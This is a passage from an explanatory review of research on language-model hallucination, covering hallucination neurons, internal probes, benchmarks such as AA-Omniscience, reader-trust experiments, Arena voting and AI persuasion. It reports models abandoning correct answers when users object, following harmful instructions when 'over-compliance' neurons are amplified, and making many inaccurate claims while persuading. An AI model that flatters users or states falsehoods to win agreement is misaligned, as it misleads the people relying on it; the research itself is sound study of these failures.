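In *H-Neurons* (2025), Gao, Chen and colleagues looked for signs of hallucination in still smaller parts of a network. They asked six models, with 4 to 70 billion parameters, the same trivia questions, repeating each question ten times. For each model they kept 1,000 questions that it always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining. A classifier then picked out the neurons, the smallest units of the MLP blocks, that best predicted a wrong answer, and it needed fewer than one neuron in a thousand.

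For Llama 3.3 70B, these neurons identified hallucinations with 83% accuracy on trivia and 97% on questions about invented things, compared with 68% and 70% for random neurons. The method was less reliable than those figures suggest, since its accuracy on invented things was only 43% for Llama 3.1 8B, below the 50% expected from guessing.

Amplifying the neurons generally made models more willing to accept false premises, such as that cats have feathers. It also made them more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and to follow harmful instructions. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons encode "over-compliance", a tendency to give users what they ask for at the expense of truth or safety.

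The team traces the neurons to pretraining. Classifiers trained on the chat models also predicted errors in the corresponding pretrained models, and post-training changed these neurons relatively little. This is good evidence that the predictive signal exists before post-training, and it fits the mathematical argument that pretraining produces false statements. But it doesn't establish that the neurons already caused over-compliance at that stage, because the team tested that effect only in the chat models.

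*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) independently repeated the search on two Gemma-based models with 4 billion parameters, and its results support the detection result more than the idea of special neurons. Its classifiers also predicted hallucinations, with AUROCs from 0.61 to 0.97, but many neurons share the signal. In Gemma 3, 19 of the 22 selected neurons behaved much like unselected ones, and no neuron appeared in the results for all three question sets. Switching off the selected neurons had little effect, lowering Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, compared with 48.2% when random neurons were switched off.

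### False claims about familiar subjects

The Karpathy example suggests that a false answer can resemble a remembered fact inside the model. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using two models and about 12,000 factual prompts. They blocked information from the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. If a false answer depended heavily on the name, they called it an associated hallucination. An example is saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, because the two names often occur together. If the answer depended little on the name, they called it unassociated, as when a model guesses a birthplace for someone obscure.

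In Llama 3 8B, detection methods separated unassociated hallucinations from correct answers with AUROCs of about 0.86 to 0.93, but the range was only 0.48 to 0.69 for associated ones. Training the model to decline had the same limitation, as the model learned to decline 82% of the questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 33% of those that had led to associated ones.

Cheang and colleagues conclude that internal activity mainly reflects whether a model is recalling something, not whether what it recalls is true. Associated hallucinations made up only about 16% of Llama's errors, but they were concentrated among popular subjects. People often ask about popular subjects, so these hallucinations may make up a larger share of the errors they encounter.

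### What a probe may be reading

A probe may succeed by picking up features of the question that have nothing to do with what the model has learned. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (Wagner, 2026) found that probes on five models distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions in the SelfAware benchmark with AUROCs of 0.97 to 0.99. But a classifier given only the words of the question reached 0.87, because the unanswerable questions tend to be philosophical and use different vocabulary. KUQ may have a similar weakness, since its unanswerable questions are also of a distinctive kind.

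Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, in *Masked by Consensus*, used probes to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly, based on either its own internal activity or another model's activity on the same question. The two worked about equally well on standard tests, so the probes may be detecting how hard a question is for models in general. *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) found that ten simple features of the visible answer predicted errors in ordinary generated text at least as well as internal activity did. Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Know More Than They Show*, found information about truthfulness inside models, but a probe for one kind of task did not generalise to every other kind.

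*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) compared probes of a model's internal activity with classifiers that used only features of the question. In Qwen3-1.7B, the internal activity improved predictions of whether an answer would be right by at most three percentage points. In Llama 3.2 3B, it improved them by 21 to 25 points on two other question sets. Meta's post-training for Llama 3 included examples of declining to answer questions that the model got confidently wrong, which might explain the difference.

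Kazei's test also shows that whether a model declines a question can be a poor guide to whether it knows the answer. Qwen3-1.7B declined 147 questions, all about events after its training data ended. It answered all 153 questions about obscure earlier facts, such as who won the Best Actor award at the 1968 Oscars, but got about two thirds of them wrong.

### From available information to behaviour

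The best evidence that models fail to use available information comes from questions that people asked naturally. Wagner took 1,000 questions from a Reddit forum, half of which rested on a false premise. The wording was a much weaker clue to a false premise here, with an AUROC of 0.59. The models' confidence in their answers was close to chance, at 0.49 to 0.58, and asking them directly whether the premise was sound reached 0.67 at best. Probes reached 0.69 to 0.78.

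That advantage was modest but useful in practice. When Wagner told a model to check premises, it challenged sound and false ones alike. When Wagner used a probe to choose which questions got the instruction, the share of justified challenges tripled. The model could already correct false premises, and its internal activity contained some information about which questions had them, but the instruction alone did not get the model to use that information.

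Kazei made Qwen3-1.7B begin every response with the opening of a refusal, but only about a third of those responses ended as refusals. In the rest, the model went back to answering. So although Nguyen and colleagues' margin is a good predictor of what a model will do without intervention, forcing the margin in one direction may not control the whole response.

When a model hallucinates about unfamiliar names or unanswerable questions, it is partly failing to use information it already has, and training for abstention can build on that information. This explanation fits associated hallucinations poorly, because the model's internal activity shows little sign of error. Correcting them will probably require better knowledge or an outside source. The relative share of the two kinds in the largest commercial models is unknown, since most of this research used open models with 14 billion parameters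 or fewer.

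## Benchmark results: how often current models make things up, and what averages hide

Researchers can rarely look inside the largest commercial models, but anyone can ask them questions and count the wrong answers. In late 2026, the results vary widely between developers. On AA-Omniscience, a hard test of factual recall, two of Google's Gemini 4 models gave wrong answers to about 4% of the questions they did not answer correctly. The figure for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 was about 57%, but it ranked first overall because it answered many more questions correctly.

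### How AA-Omniscience works

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched the test in November 2025. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes the original 6,000 questions, which cover 42 topics in six domains: business, health, law, software engineering, the humanities and social sciences, and science, engineering and mathematics. GPT-5 wrote the questions from sources such as official documentation, and the team tried them on models from several developers to make sure they were hard enough. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke, in million Btu per short ton to one decimal place. The right answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partly correct and 28.0 as wrong.

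Models have to answer from memory, without web search or documents. The instructions say that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong, but they don't give the size of the penalty, so the test goes only part of the way to an open rubric. Another language model then grades each answer as correct, partly correct (*p*), incorrect (*i*) or not attempted (*a*). Artificial Analysis reports accuracy and the net score per 100 questions, neither of which gives any credit for a partly correct answer. It also reports a hallucination rate:

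hallucination rate = *i* / (*p* + *i* + *a*)

The hallucination rate leaves out every question the model got right, which makes it easy to misread. Gemini 3 Flash had a rate of 91%, and TechRadar's *Gemini 3 Flash is smart* explained that this didn't mean 91% of its answers were false. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* defined the rate as the share of false responses among incorrect attempts, but that definition would give every model a rate of 100%.

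The table shows four models from late 2025. The accuracy figure for Gemini 3 Pro comes from *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, and the figures for wrong answers are calculated from the published rates and scores.

| Model | Right, per 100 questions | Wrong, per 100 questions | Hallucination rate | Net score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 54 | 41 | 88% | 13 |
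| Claude 4.1 Opus | 36 | 31 | 48% | 5 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 16 | 22 | 26% | −6 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 39 | 49 | 81% | −10 |

Jackson and colleagues tested 36 models before Gemini 3 Pro came out, and only three scored above zero, the score a program would get for declining every question. Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small model, had the lowest hallucination rate but still gave more wrong answers than right ones, because it lacked the knowledge to answer most of the questions. Gemini 3 Pro then took first place, even though its hallucination rate was higher than GPT-5's.

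As with SimpleQA, the questions are hard by design, so none of these figures is an everyday error rate. The questions are also all in English, and many of the sources are from English-speaking countries. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that using GPT-5 to write the questions could favour related models. The grading can be harsh. In one example from the grader's instructions, the right answer is version 1.5.0 of a piece of software, and "1.5" is graded incorrect rather than partly correct.

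### The leading models in late 2026

Artificial Analysis replaced the questions in October 2026. The company says the new version has 3,000 questions, drops those that had become too easy and the 600 it had published, and corrects others that were ambiguous or wrong. Most models score lower on the new version, and scores from the two versions are not directly comparable.

In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest effort setting answered 79% of questions correctly and had a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so the model answered 12% of questions wrong. It declined or only partly answered the other 9%. Of the questions it didn't get right, it gave wrong answers to 57%.

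Gemini 4 Carbon and Gemini 4 Argon have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4% each. Their accuracy is at most about 66%, because at that hallucination rate a higher accuracy would have given them one of the three highest net scores, all of which belong to Fable 5.2 at different effort settings. So per 100 questions, the Gemini models get at least 13 fewer right than Fable 5.2, but they also get at most about 4 wrong, compared with 12 for Fable 5.2.

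Which model is more useful depends on how serious an error is. If each wrong answer lost three points, Fable 5.2 would score 79 − 36 = 43, and Carbon would beat it with any accuracy above about 49%. If each lost nine points, Fable 5.2 would score −29, worse than if it had declined every question, and Carbon would need only about 5% accuracy to beat it. The models answered these hard questions from memory, whereas a person with a search engine could try looking up the answers.

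Fable's scores also don't come from a single model, because Anthropic's service sends some requests flagged by its safety system to a different Claude model. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested the earlier Fable 5 in June, this happened in about 8% of the tasks in its main set of tests, mostly on scientific questions.

### Why the hallucination rate can rise as models learn more

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly. It gets 10 wrong because its training text contained common misconceptions, and declines the other 50 because the subjects are unfamiliar. Its hallucination rate, which is wrong answers divided by wrong answers plus declined questions, is 10/60, or 17%. The developer then trains a larger model that can also answer 40 of the 50 unfamiliar questions. Accuracy doubles to 80% and the number of wrong answers stays at 10, but the hallucination rate rises to 10/20,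 or 50%.

The questions that remain are also likely to be the ones where a model has most trouble recognising its errors. Cheang and colleagues found that false claims about familiar subjects look much like correct ones inside a model, and a model that knows more is familiar with more subjects. Faulty questions also matter more. If 3% of the answers in the key were wrong, as Wei and colleagues estimated for SimpleQA, a model that gave the true answer to every question would be marked wrong on those 3%. Those would be its only misses, so its hallucination rate would be 100%.

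Fable 5.1, released in September 2026, shows the effect on a smaller scale. Artificial Analysis (2026) measured its accuracy at 67.2%, up from 65.4% for Fable 5, and its hallucination rate at 72.6%, up from 63.6%. That nine-point rise means fewer than two extra wrong answers per 100 questions (from 22.0 to 23.8). The number of right answers rose by the same amount, so the net score didn't change.

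A very low hallucination rate can also be a sign that a model knows little. In September 2026, the tiny MiniCPM5-1B had the lowest rate of any model in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results, at 1%. Another very small model, LFM3-1.7B, has the third-lowest rate on the current version, at 8%. Such a model can most easily reach a rate this low by declining to answer nearly every question.

None of the three percentages is enough by itself. Accuracy doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions. The error rate, meaning wrong answers as a share of all questions, doesn't show how much a model knows, and neither does the hallucination rate. But any two of them determine the third:

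error rate = (1 − accuracy) × hallucination rate

If a developer publishes only one of these figures, users can't work out the others.

### Different subjects and different tasks

An average over 42 topics can hide large differences between them. In Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson and colleagues, 2025), Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score overall and led in law, software engineering and the humanities, but GPT-5.1 was the most reliable on business questions, and Grok 4 on health and on science, engineering and mathematics. A hospital that chose the top model overall would therefore have missed the most reliable one for health, at least on questions like those in the benchmark. The cheaper Grok 4 Fast came seventh in science, engineering and mathematics but sixteenth overall.

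The differences between tasks are larger still. SimpleQA Verified, a cleaned set of 1,000 SimpleQA questions, tests recall of short facts. Google DeepMind (2025) reported scores of 54.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 72.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. This is a real gain in knowledge, but the score measures right answers and doesn't show whether the newer model is more willing to decline to answer. Other evidence suggests it isn't. When Kalai and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on the original SimpleQA, it got 71% right and 28% wrong, which is a hallucination rate of about 97% by Artificial Analysis's definition. On AA-Omniscience, both models had a hallucination rate of 88%.

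FACTS, a set of tests from Google, averages a model's scores on four tasks: recalling facts, answering from a supplied document, answering questions about images, and using a search tool. In December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest overall score, 68.8%. CCStartup reports that it scored 83.8% on search, which means it averaged about 64% on the other three tasks. Models generally did worst on images. Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 3 Pro's error rate was 55% lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's on search and 35% lower on recall, so access to search seems to have helped the newer model more than better memory did.

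FACTS has two weaknesses as a guide to hallucination. Google built it, and Google's models took first and second place. The headline figure also rewards accuracy, and an abstention can't count as a correct answer. On the search task, Gemini 3 Pro declined to answer less often than GPT-5 or Claude 4.5 Opus, which may have helped its score.

Models can avoid falsehoods much more easily when summarising a supplied text, because the text contains everything they need. The software company Vectara runs a leaderboard that measures how often a model's summary contains something the source doesn't support. The Day After AI's *Gemini 2.0 Flash Hits 0.7% Hallucination Rate* reports that in October 2025 Gemini 2.0 Flash came second with 0.7%, behind a specialised model from AntGroup with 0.6%. Gemini 2.0 Flash was an old, inexpensive model by then, and few people would have expected it to rank near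 the top on factual recall.

The 0.7% is a share of summaries, while Gemini 3 Pro's 88% on AA-Omniscience is a share of the questions it failed to get right, so the two rates can't be meaningfully compared. Vectara's original documents were also short. In November 2025 the company moved to longer and harder ones, and several leading reasoning models, including Gemini 3 Pro, had rates above 10%, while the small Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite stayed at about 3%. The ranking on this task was therefore almost the reverse of the ranking on recall. Vectara detects unsupported claims with its own software, which makes mistakes. The test also gives little credit for a good summary, and a model could do well by copying sentences from the source.

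*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) is closer to how people use chatbots for professional work. Each conversation starts with one of 950 questions about legal cases, medical guidelines, research or programming, and continues with follow-up questions. The model has to cite a source for its factual claims, and an automated judge retrieves the source and checks whether it supports them. The best system, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%, compared with about 60% without search.

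Search therefore halved the hallucination rate but left it high. Models often cited a real source that didn't say what they claimed. Early errors can also affect later replies, because the model's input includes the conversation so far. Single-question tests can't detect this. However, HalluHard counts a true claim with the wrong citation as a hallucination, and Fan and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions. Claude Opus 4.5 is also a year old, so 30% is a poor estimate for current models.

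### Right on one try, wrong on another

All of these scores are averages over many questions, and most use only one answer per question. Jackson and colleagues defended using one answer by running a sample of models ten times and showing that the overall score hardly changed. But the average can stay the same while individual answers change. If a model answers a different 80 of 100 questions correctly on each run, it scores 80% every time, yet a user who asks the same question twice may get one right answer and one wrong one.

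Kelly and colleagues at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that are easy for people (*Humanity's First Exam*, November 2026). They built the set starting from questions that at least one model had got wrong. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and close variants of the same question.

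A small failure rate can produce a drop of this size. If a model has an independent 3% chance of failing on each of five tries, it will get all five right about 86% of the time (0.97⁵ ≈ 0.86). Real errors are not independent, because some questions are harder than others, but the calculation shows why a score of 97% is less reassuring for software that runs the same task thousands of times.

Misreading an image accounted for 73% of these errors, so most were not invented facts. Extra reasoning also helped much less with images than with text. The exam is therefore better evidence about reliability in general than about hallucination. Its questions were also chosen because some model had failed them, so 86% probably understates how consistent models are on ordinary easy questions.

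### What followed a change in scoring

In January 2026, Artificial Analysis added AA-Omniscience to its Intelligence Index, which combines several tests into a single score. Developers pay attention to this index, and Google DeepMind's table of results for Gemini 4 begins with it. A prominent ranking now penalised wrong answers, which was a small version of what Kalai and colleagues had recommended. The change offers a rough natural experiment.

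The current index gives a 10% weight to accuracy on AA-Omniscience and a 5% weight to the non-hallucination rate, which is the share of missed questions that a model did not answer wrongly. A model that cuts its hallucination rate from 88% to 4% with no change in accuracy therefore gains 4.2 points. In Google DeepMind's table, Gemini 4 Carbon has 59 points, Claude Opus 5.5 has 58 and GPT-6 Astra has 57, so a gain of that size could easily decide which model comes first.

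The table compares models from before and after the change. Where Artificial Analysis's summaries give only a net score, the rate is calculated from that score and the model's accuracy, or from the highest accuracy the model could have had.

| Developer | Late 2025 | 2026, original questions | Late 2026, new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro: 88% | Gemini 3.1 Pro: at most 55% | Gemini 4 Carbon: 4% |
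| xAI | Grok 4: 64% | Grok 4.20: 17% | |
| OpenAI | GPT-5: 81% | GPT-5.5: about 86%; GPT-6 Astra: at most 64% | |
| Anthropic | Claude 4.1 Opus: 48% | Claude Opus 5: 50%; Fable 5.1: 73% | Fable 5.2: 57% |

Hallucination rates for Google's and xAI's models fell far and quickly. The figures for Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.20 come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* results in April 2026, three months after the change. Gemini 3.1 Pro's net score was 20 points higher than Gemini 3 Pro's at launch, although its accuracy was at most about 56%. Nearly all the improvement must have come from fewer wrong answers. Google's cheaper models improved too. Search Engine World's *Gemini 3.5 Flash* reports a fall of 31 points to 61%.

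OpenAI's hallucination rate was still about 86% in April and had fallen by September. Anthropic's models had the three lowest rates when the test launched, but its rate later rose. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* found that Opus 5 answered more often when it was uncertain, and Fable 5.1 did so even more. This did little damage to Anthropic's ranking, because accuracy counts twice as much as the hallucination rate in the index. Fable 5.1 had the highest index score of any model when it came out.

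In August, Artificial Analysis (2026) also switched its grader to a newer model, GPT-5.6 Luna, and reported that most models moved by less than a point on the index. The hallucination rate could change much more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 costs twice as much* gave Fable 5's rate as 55% in June, and Artificial Analysis gave it as 63.6% in September. The published scores imply that wrong answers barely changed, from about 21 to 22 per 100, while right answers rose from about 61 to 65. The new grader had probably accepted some answers that the old one marked as partly correct. The rate rose because fewer questions were left without a fully correct answer. On the index, the higher accuracy and the higher hallucination rate almost exactly cancelled out.

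A change of this size can't explain Grok 4.20's 17%, which also came months before the new grader. The new questions in October are a bigger problem for Gemini 4, because its 4% can't be compared with any earlier figure. Removing questions that almost every model got right should hardly affect a rate that ignores right answers, but correcting and adding questions might. The gap between Carbon and Fable 5.2 is safer evidence, because the same grader scored both models on the same questions. Whatever the exact trend, some developers now have models that decline to answer when they don't know, while others have chosen models that usually guess.

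Developers' own documents don't establish why. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, published five months before the index changed, describes rewarding a model for admitting that it couldn't do a task. So at least one developer was already working on the problem by then, and its hallucination rate on this test stayed high for months afterwards. Google has disclosed less. Werth, in *Google refuses to disclose Gemini 3.5 Flash hallucination rates, raising transparency concerns*, criticises the company for withholding the kind of figures that Anthropic and OpenAI publish in system cards. The Gemini 4 results table includes the index but no separate hallucination rate. Neither OpenAI nor Google has published an experiment that would connect the index to its training.

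Timing alone can't establish that connection. The new index reached every developer at once, so there was no comparison group, and other pressures arrived in the same few months. OpenAI's preprint on accuracy scoring came out in September 2025, AA-Omniscience itself in November, and news reports about Gemini 3's high hallucination rates soon followed. Customers may also have complained. If the index influenced training, one would expect rates to fall, as they did at Google and xAI, but Anthropic's rate rose, which shows that the index didn't force developers to lower theirs. Better evidence would come from comparing two versions of a model that differ only in whether the developer used the index to select them.

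The index could also discourage very knowledgeable models from learning more, because declining a question can raise the score more than learning the answer. Fable 5.2, for example, had 79 right answers, 12 wrong and 9 others. If it declined one of the questions it now gets wrong, its hallucination rate would fall to 11/21 and its index score would rise by about 0.24 points. If it learned the right answer instead, its accuracy would rise by a point, but its hallucination rate would fall only to 11/20, and the index would rise by about 0.21. If it learned the answer to a question it already declines, its hallucination rate would rise to 12/20 and the index would fall by about 0.04. A net score avoids this problem because a right answer always adds a point.

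Most of the index still doesn't reward abstention. HLE-Diamond, a set of 1,000 expert questions that makes up 10% of the index, asks models for a confidence score but counts only right answers. Artificial Analysis is stricter in a separate test of legal work, which isn't part of the index. Since a 2026 update, Artificial Analysis has checked each document a model produces for that test against the case files. A document with a material hallucination gets no credit, even if it meets every other requirement.

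## Experiments with readers: how fluency, length and confidence affect trust

Unlike a benchmark's grader, someone who asks a chatbot a question usually has only the reply and no answer key, so the harm a false answer does depends partly on whether its wording makes people trust it. Experiments support the practical worry behind Bender and colleagues' argument that readers supply part of a text's coherence themselves. People are poor at telling right answers from wrong ones by reading them, and extra length or a confident tone raises their trust whether or not the answer is right. The evidence on fluency is thinner and comes mainly from one small study of translation.

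### Clumsy and fluent mistranslations

The stochastic-parrots paper's warning about fluent mistranslations relied on a pilot study by Martindale and Carpuat (2018), *Fluency Over Adequacy*. They showed US adults five machine translations of news passages, presented as the output of one system. The fourth translation was either good, clumsy, or fluent but wrong in meaning. Participants rated their trust in the system, then saw a human translation of the passage and rated the system again.

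Among the 32 people who saw the clumsy version, average trust in the system fell from 3.50 to 2.31, but it recovered as soon as they saw another good translation. Among the 28 who saw the fluent mistranslation, trust fell by 0.21, which was not significantly different from the change among the 29 who saw a good translation. Martindale and Carpuat had expected the fluent error to reduce trust more, because earlier research on automation had found that people lose the most trust when they accept a suggestion and then learn it was wrong.

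The sample was so small that the result for the fluent error is consistent with a real fall in trust of up to about 0.8. The study also used only one example of each kind of error, and it didn't check whether participants noticed that the human translation contradicted the fluent one, so they may have missed the error even with the correct version to compare. The clumsy version was so hard to follow that half of the otherwise successful participants failed a simple question about its meaning, so losing trust in the system was a reasonable response.

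### Model confidence and reader confidence

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) tested whether readers can judge from a model's explanations how likely its answers are to be right. GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and a small version of GPT-4o answered trivia questions. The team calculated each model's confidence from the probabilities it assigned, then had it write an explanation of its answer. The 301 participants saw the questions and explanations but not the probabilities, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

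Readers who saw the models' ordinary explanations did little better than guessing at telling right answers from wrong ones. Their estimates had an AUROC of about 0.59 to 0.60, compared with 0.75 to 0.78 for the models' own confidence. Readers who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were not significantly better at this.

Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, partly because of the study's design. The team chose questions that covered the whole range of model confidence, and the models got only 50% to 63% of them right. Readers used to a chatbot that answers most everyday questions well would expect higher accuracy than that. The low AUROC is stronger evidence, because it depends only on whether readers rated right answers higher than wrong ones.

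In a second experiment, the team varied the explanations' length and stated confidence. Long explanations typically had 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones had 24 to 34. The briefest responses gave only the answer and how sure the model was, in about nine words. Readers were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at judging whether those answers were correct. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the nine-word responses.

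Readers had least confidence in answers that began "I am not sure" and most in those that began "I am sure". Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a model whose wording matched its confidence, by keeping only the ratings for which the two happened to agree. In those cases, readers estimated the models' accuracy more closely and were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. But no participant used such a model, so the experiment can't show how people would behave once they learned that its hedges were informative.

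Matching the wording also didn't help participants answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, since knowing that an answer is doubtful is of limited use to someone with no other source. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, compared with 39% for the model's answers to those questions.

### Hedges, labels and warnings

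Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, found that publicly available models seldom expressed uncertainty without prompting, even when they were wrong. When the models were asked to state their confidence, an average of 47% of their confident answers were wrong. In the team's experiments, users relied heavily on answers whether or not the wording marked them as certain, so readers apparently treat a plain statement much like a confident one.

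Developers could attach a confidence label to each answer. Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), in *When Should I Trust This?*, tested this on 5,151 US adults who used generative AI at least monthly. Each person saw one screenshot of a chatbot answering a question about a house plant, a physics calculation or a drug dose. Some answers were right and others wrong, and most versions included a high or low confidence label, a percentage, source icons, or some combination of sources and confident or doubtful wording.

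Participants rated the accuracy of answers from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). Right answers averaged 3.78 and wrong ones 3.63. Labelling an answer as high rather than low confidence raised its rating by about 0.15, as much as being right did. The experimenters had assigned the labels at random, so they gave no information about which answers were right. Labels that tracked accuracy might help readers, but a badly calibrated model's labels could cancel out their slight ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

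People interpret confidence figures differently. In interviews with eight chatbot users, Warren and colleagues found that some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One thought high confidence meant the chatbot had checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to.

More detailed signals of uncertainty can backfire. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026) tested several ways of showing a model's uncertainty and found that marking individual words made people agree with the AI more often. It reports no improvement in spotting errors from these marks. Showing uncertainty about the relations between parts of an answer led people to click fewer links and do fewer web searches. They seem to have treated the display as a substitute for checking.

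*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a research review, describes an experiment in which 400 people solved logic and estimation problems with AI advice. A permanent disclaimer and highlighting of uncertain words both made people less likely to follow wrong advice in at least some versions of the task. But they generally didn't make people better at following good advice and rejecting bad advice, and some participants became more confident after a poor decision. Warren and colleagues cite an earlier experiment with a similar result, in which highlighting doubtful passages also led people to reject more correct answers.

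A warning that makes people reject answers at random does more harm as models improve. If a chatbot is right 90% of the time, people will reject nine right answers for every wrong one. A useful hedge has to appear mainly on answers that are likely to be wrong, which requires a model with well-calibrated confidence.

### Trust in medical answers

Warren and colleagues' participants were a little more wary of medical answers, rating them about 0.15 points less accurate than the others. But the researchers found no sign that people separated right from wrong answers better in medicine than in gardening or physics. The wrong answer about labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, gave a starting dose of 500 mg twice a day, five times the dose in the right answer. Both answers had the same structure and ended with the same advice to consult a professional.

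*People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024) compared AI answers with doctors' answers. Participants could not tell which were which. They rated even low-accuracy AI answers about as valid, trustworthy and complete as the doctors' answers. The low-accuracy answers scored slightly higher on average, but not significantly. High-accuracy AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors' on most measures, so participants may have liked the way the AI wrote, but the comparison can't separate the effect of writing style from that of other differences between the answers.

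### Leaderboards built from votes

Readers' preferences also help determine which models become prominent. The best-known public ranking based on such preferences began in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena and is now called Arena. A visitor enters a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for one, and the site then reveals the models' names. Voters don't have to check whether either answer is true.

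Arena's *FAQ* explains that it converts the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for paired comparisons. Each model gets a strength, β, and the chance that model A beats model B is

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

Two equally strong models each win half the votes, and a difference in strength of 0.85 gives the stronger one about 70%. The program fits the strengths to all the votes, so it can compare two models that were never paired by using their results against other models.

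LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (August 2024) describes how the site's operators tried to separate the effect of style from that of content. They expanded the formula to include differences in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold phrases. Each difference is relative to the total, so 520 words against 500 counts for much less than 40 against 20. Length had by far the largest effect, with a coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 for lists. If two models are equally strong and the adjusted length difference is 1, the longer answer should win about 56% of the votes.

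Controlling for length and formatting changed the ranking considerably:

| Model | Original rank | Rank with style controlled |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest) | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 10 |

Two small models had evidently gained a lot from their style. But the analysis is observational, and LMSYS points out that longer answers can also be better, for example when they include useful reasoning. Adjusting for length may therefore remove some credit for quality. The adjustment also does not detect falsehoods, since a short, plain answer can be just as wrong.

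A developer can also tune a model to win votes. In April 2025, Meta entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick on LMArena that differed from the public release. LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" (quoted in Willison, 2025). LMArena published more than 2,000 of the model's head-to-head results, added the public version to the site and tightened its rules.

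Developers can also gain an advantage without tuning. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) criticised the site for letting some developers test models privately and publish only selected scores. If a developer tests ten equally good versions and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average.

Arena still tests unreleased models under codenames, and says companies use these tests to choose between versions. It has added some protection against inflated scores. According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, since September 2025 a model tested anonymously before release has kept a "preliminary" tag until it collects enough new votes. The site also filters out people with anomalous voting patterns and counts only votes cast before the models' names appear. It still adjusts for style, although in August 2025 it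 stopped doing so by default for models that search the web, because style affected those votes differently.

Arena made two larger changes in July 2026. It launched a leaderboard that it says ranks models by factual accuracy as well as by preference, which votes alone can't do. It also introduced AutoEval, which uses reward models to predict human preferences. Arena says AutoEval can rank new models within hours, before many people have voted. If the reward models learn voters' taste for long answers along with their better judgements, AutoEval will rank models faster but no more accurately.

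### Persuasion and accuracy

A preference for detailed answers matters more when a model is used to change someone's mind. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 UK adults discuss political issues with one of 19 models. The researchers told the models to argue for a particular position and measured how far participants' agreement with it moved on a 100-point scale, compared with that of people who had no such conversation. They used another model with web search to check 466,769 claims. On a sample, its accuracy ratings had a correlation of 0.84 with those of professional fact-checkers.

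Of eight persuasion strategies, giving people facts and evidence worked best. It moved opinion by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction just to be as persuasive as possible. When using facts and evidence, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, of which 62% were accurate. Under the other strategies, it made fewer than ten, of which 78% were accurate. A typical conversation using facts and evidence would therefore contain about ten inaccurate claims instead of about two.

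Other changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate:

| Change | Effect on persuasion (points) | Effect on share of accurate claims (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Newer instead of older version of GPT-4o | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Open models' replies chosen for predicted persuasiveness | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Open models trained to imitate persuasive conversations | +0.3 (not significant) | +4.9 |
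| Llama 3.1 405B told to use fabricated information | −0.7 (not significant) | −2.5 |

Models probably persuade by making many claims, and probably get more of them wrong when pushed to produce more. The last row suggests that falsehood itself did not persuade people, and across all the conditions the number of inaccurate claims had no detectable effect once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims. But the instruction to fabricate lowered accuracy only slightly, so it was a weak test of whether lying works.

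A follow-up, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues' *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), compared AI with human persuaders, including champion debaters. In all three of its experiments on political attitudes, the AI models used the same fact-heavy strategy, so the experiments can't show whether a more persuasive strategy would have been less accurate. Some of the models made more accurate claims than the human persuaders, while others were much less accurate.

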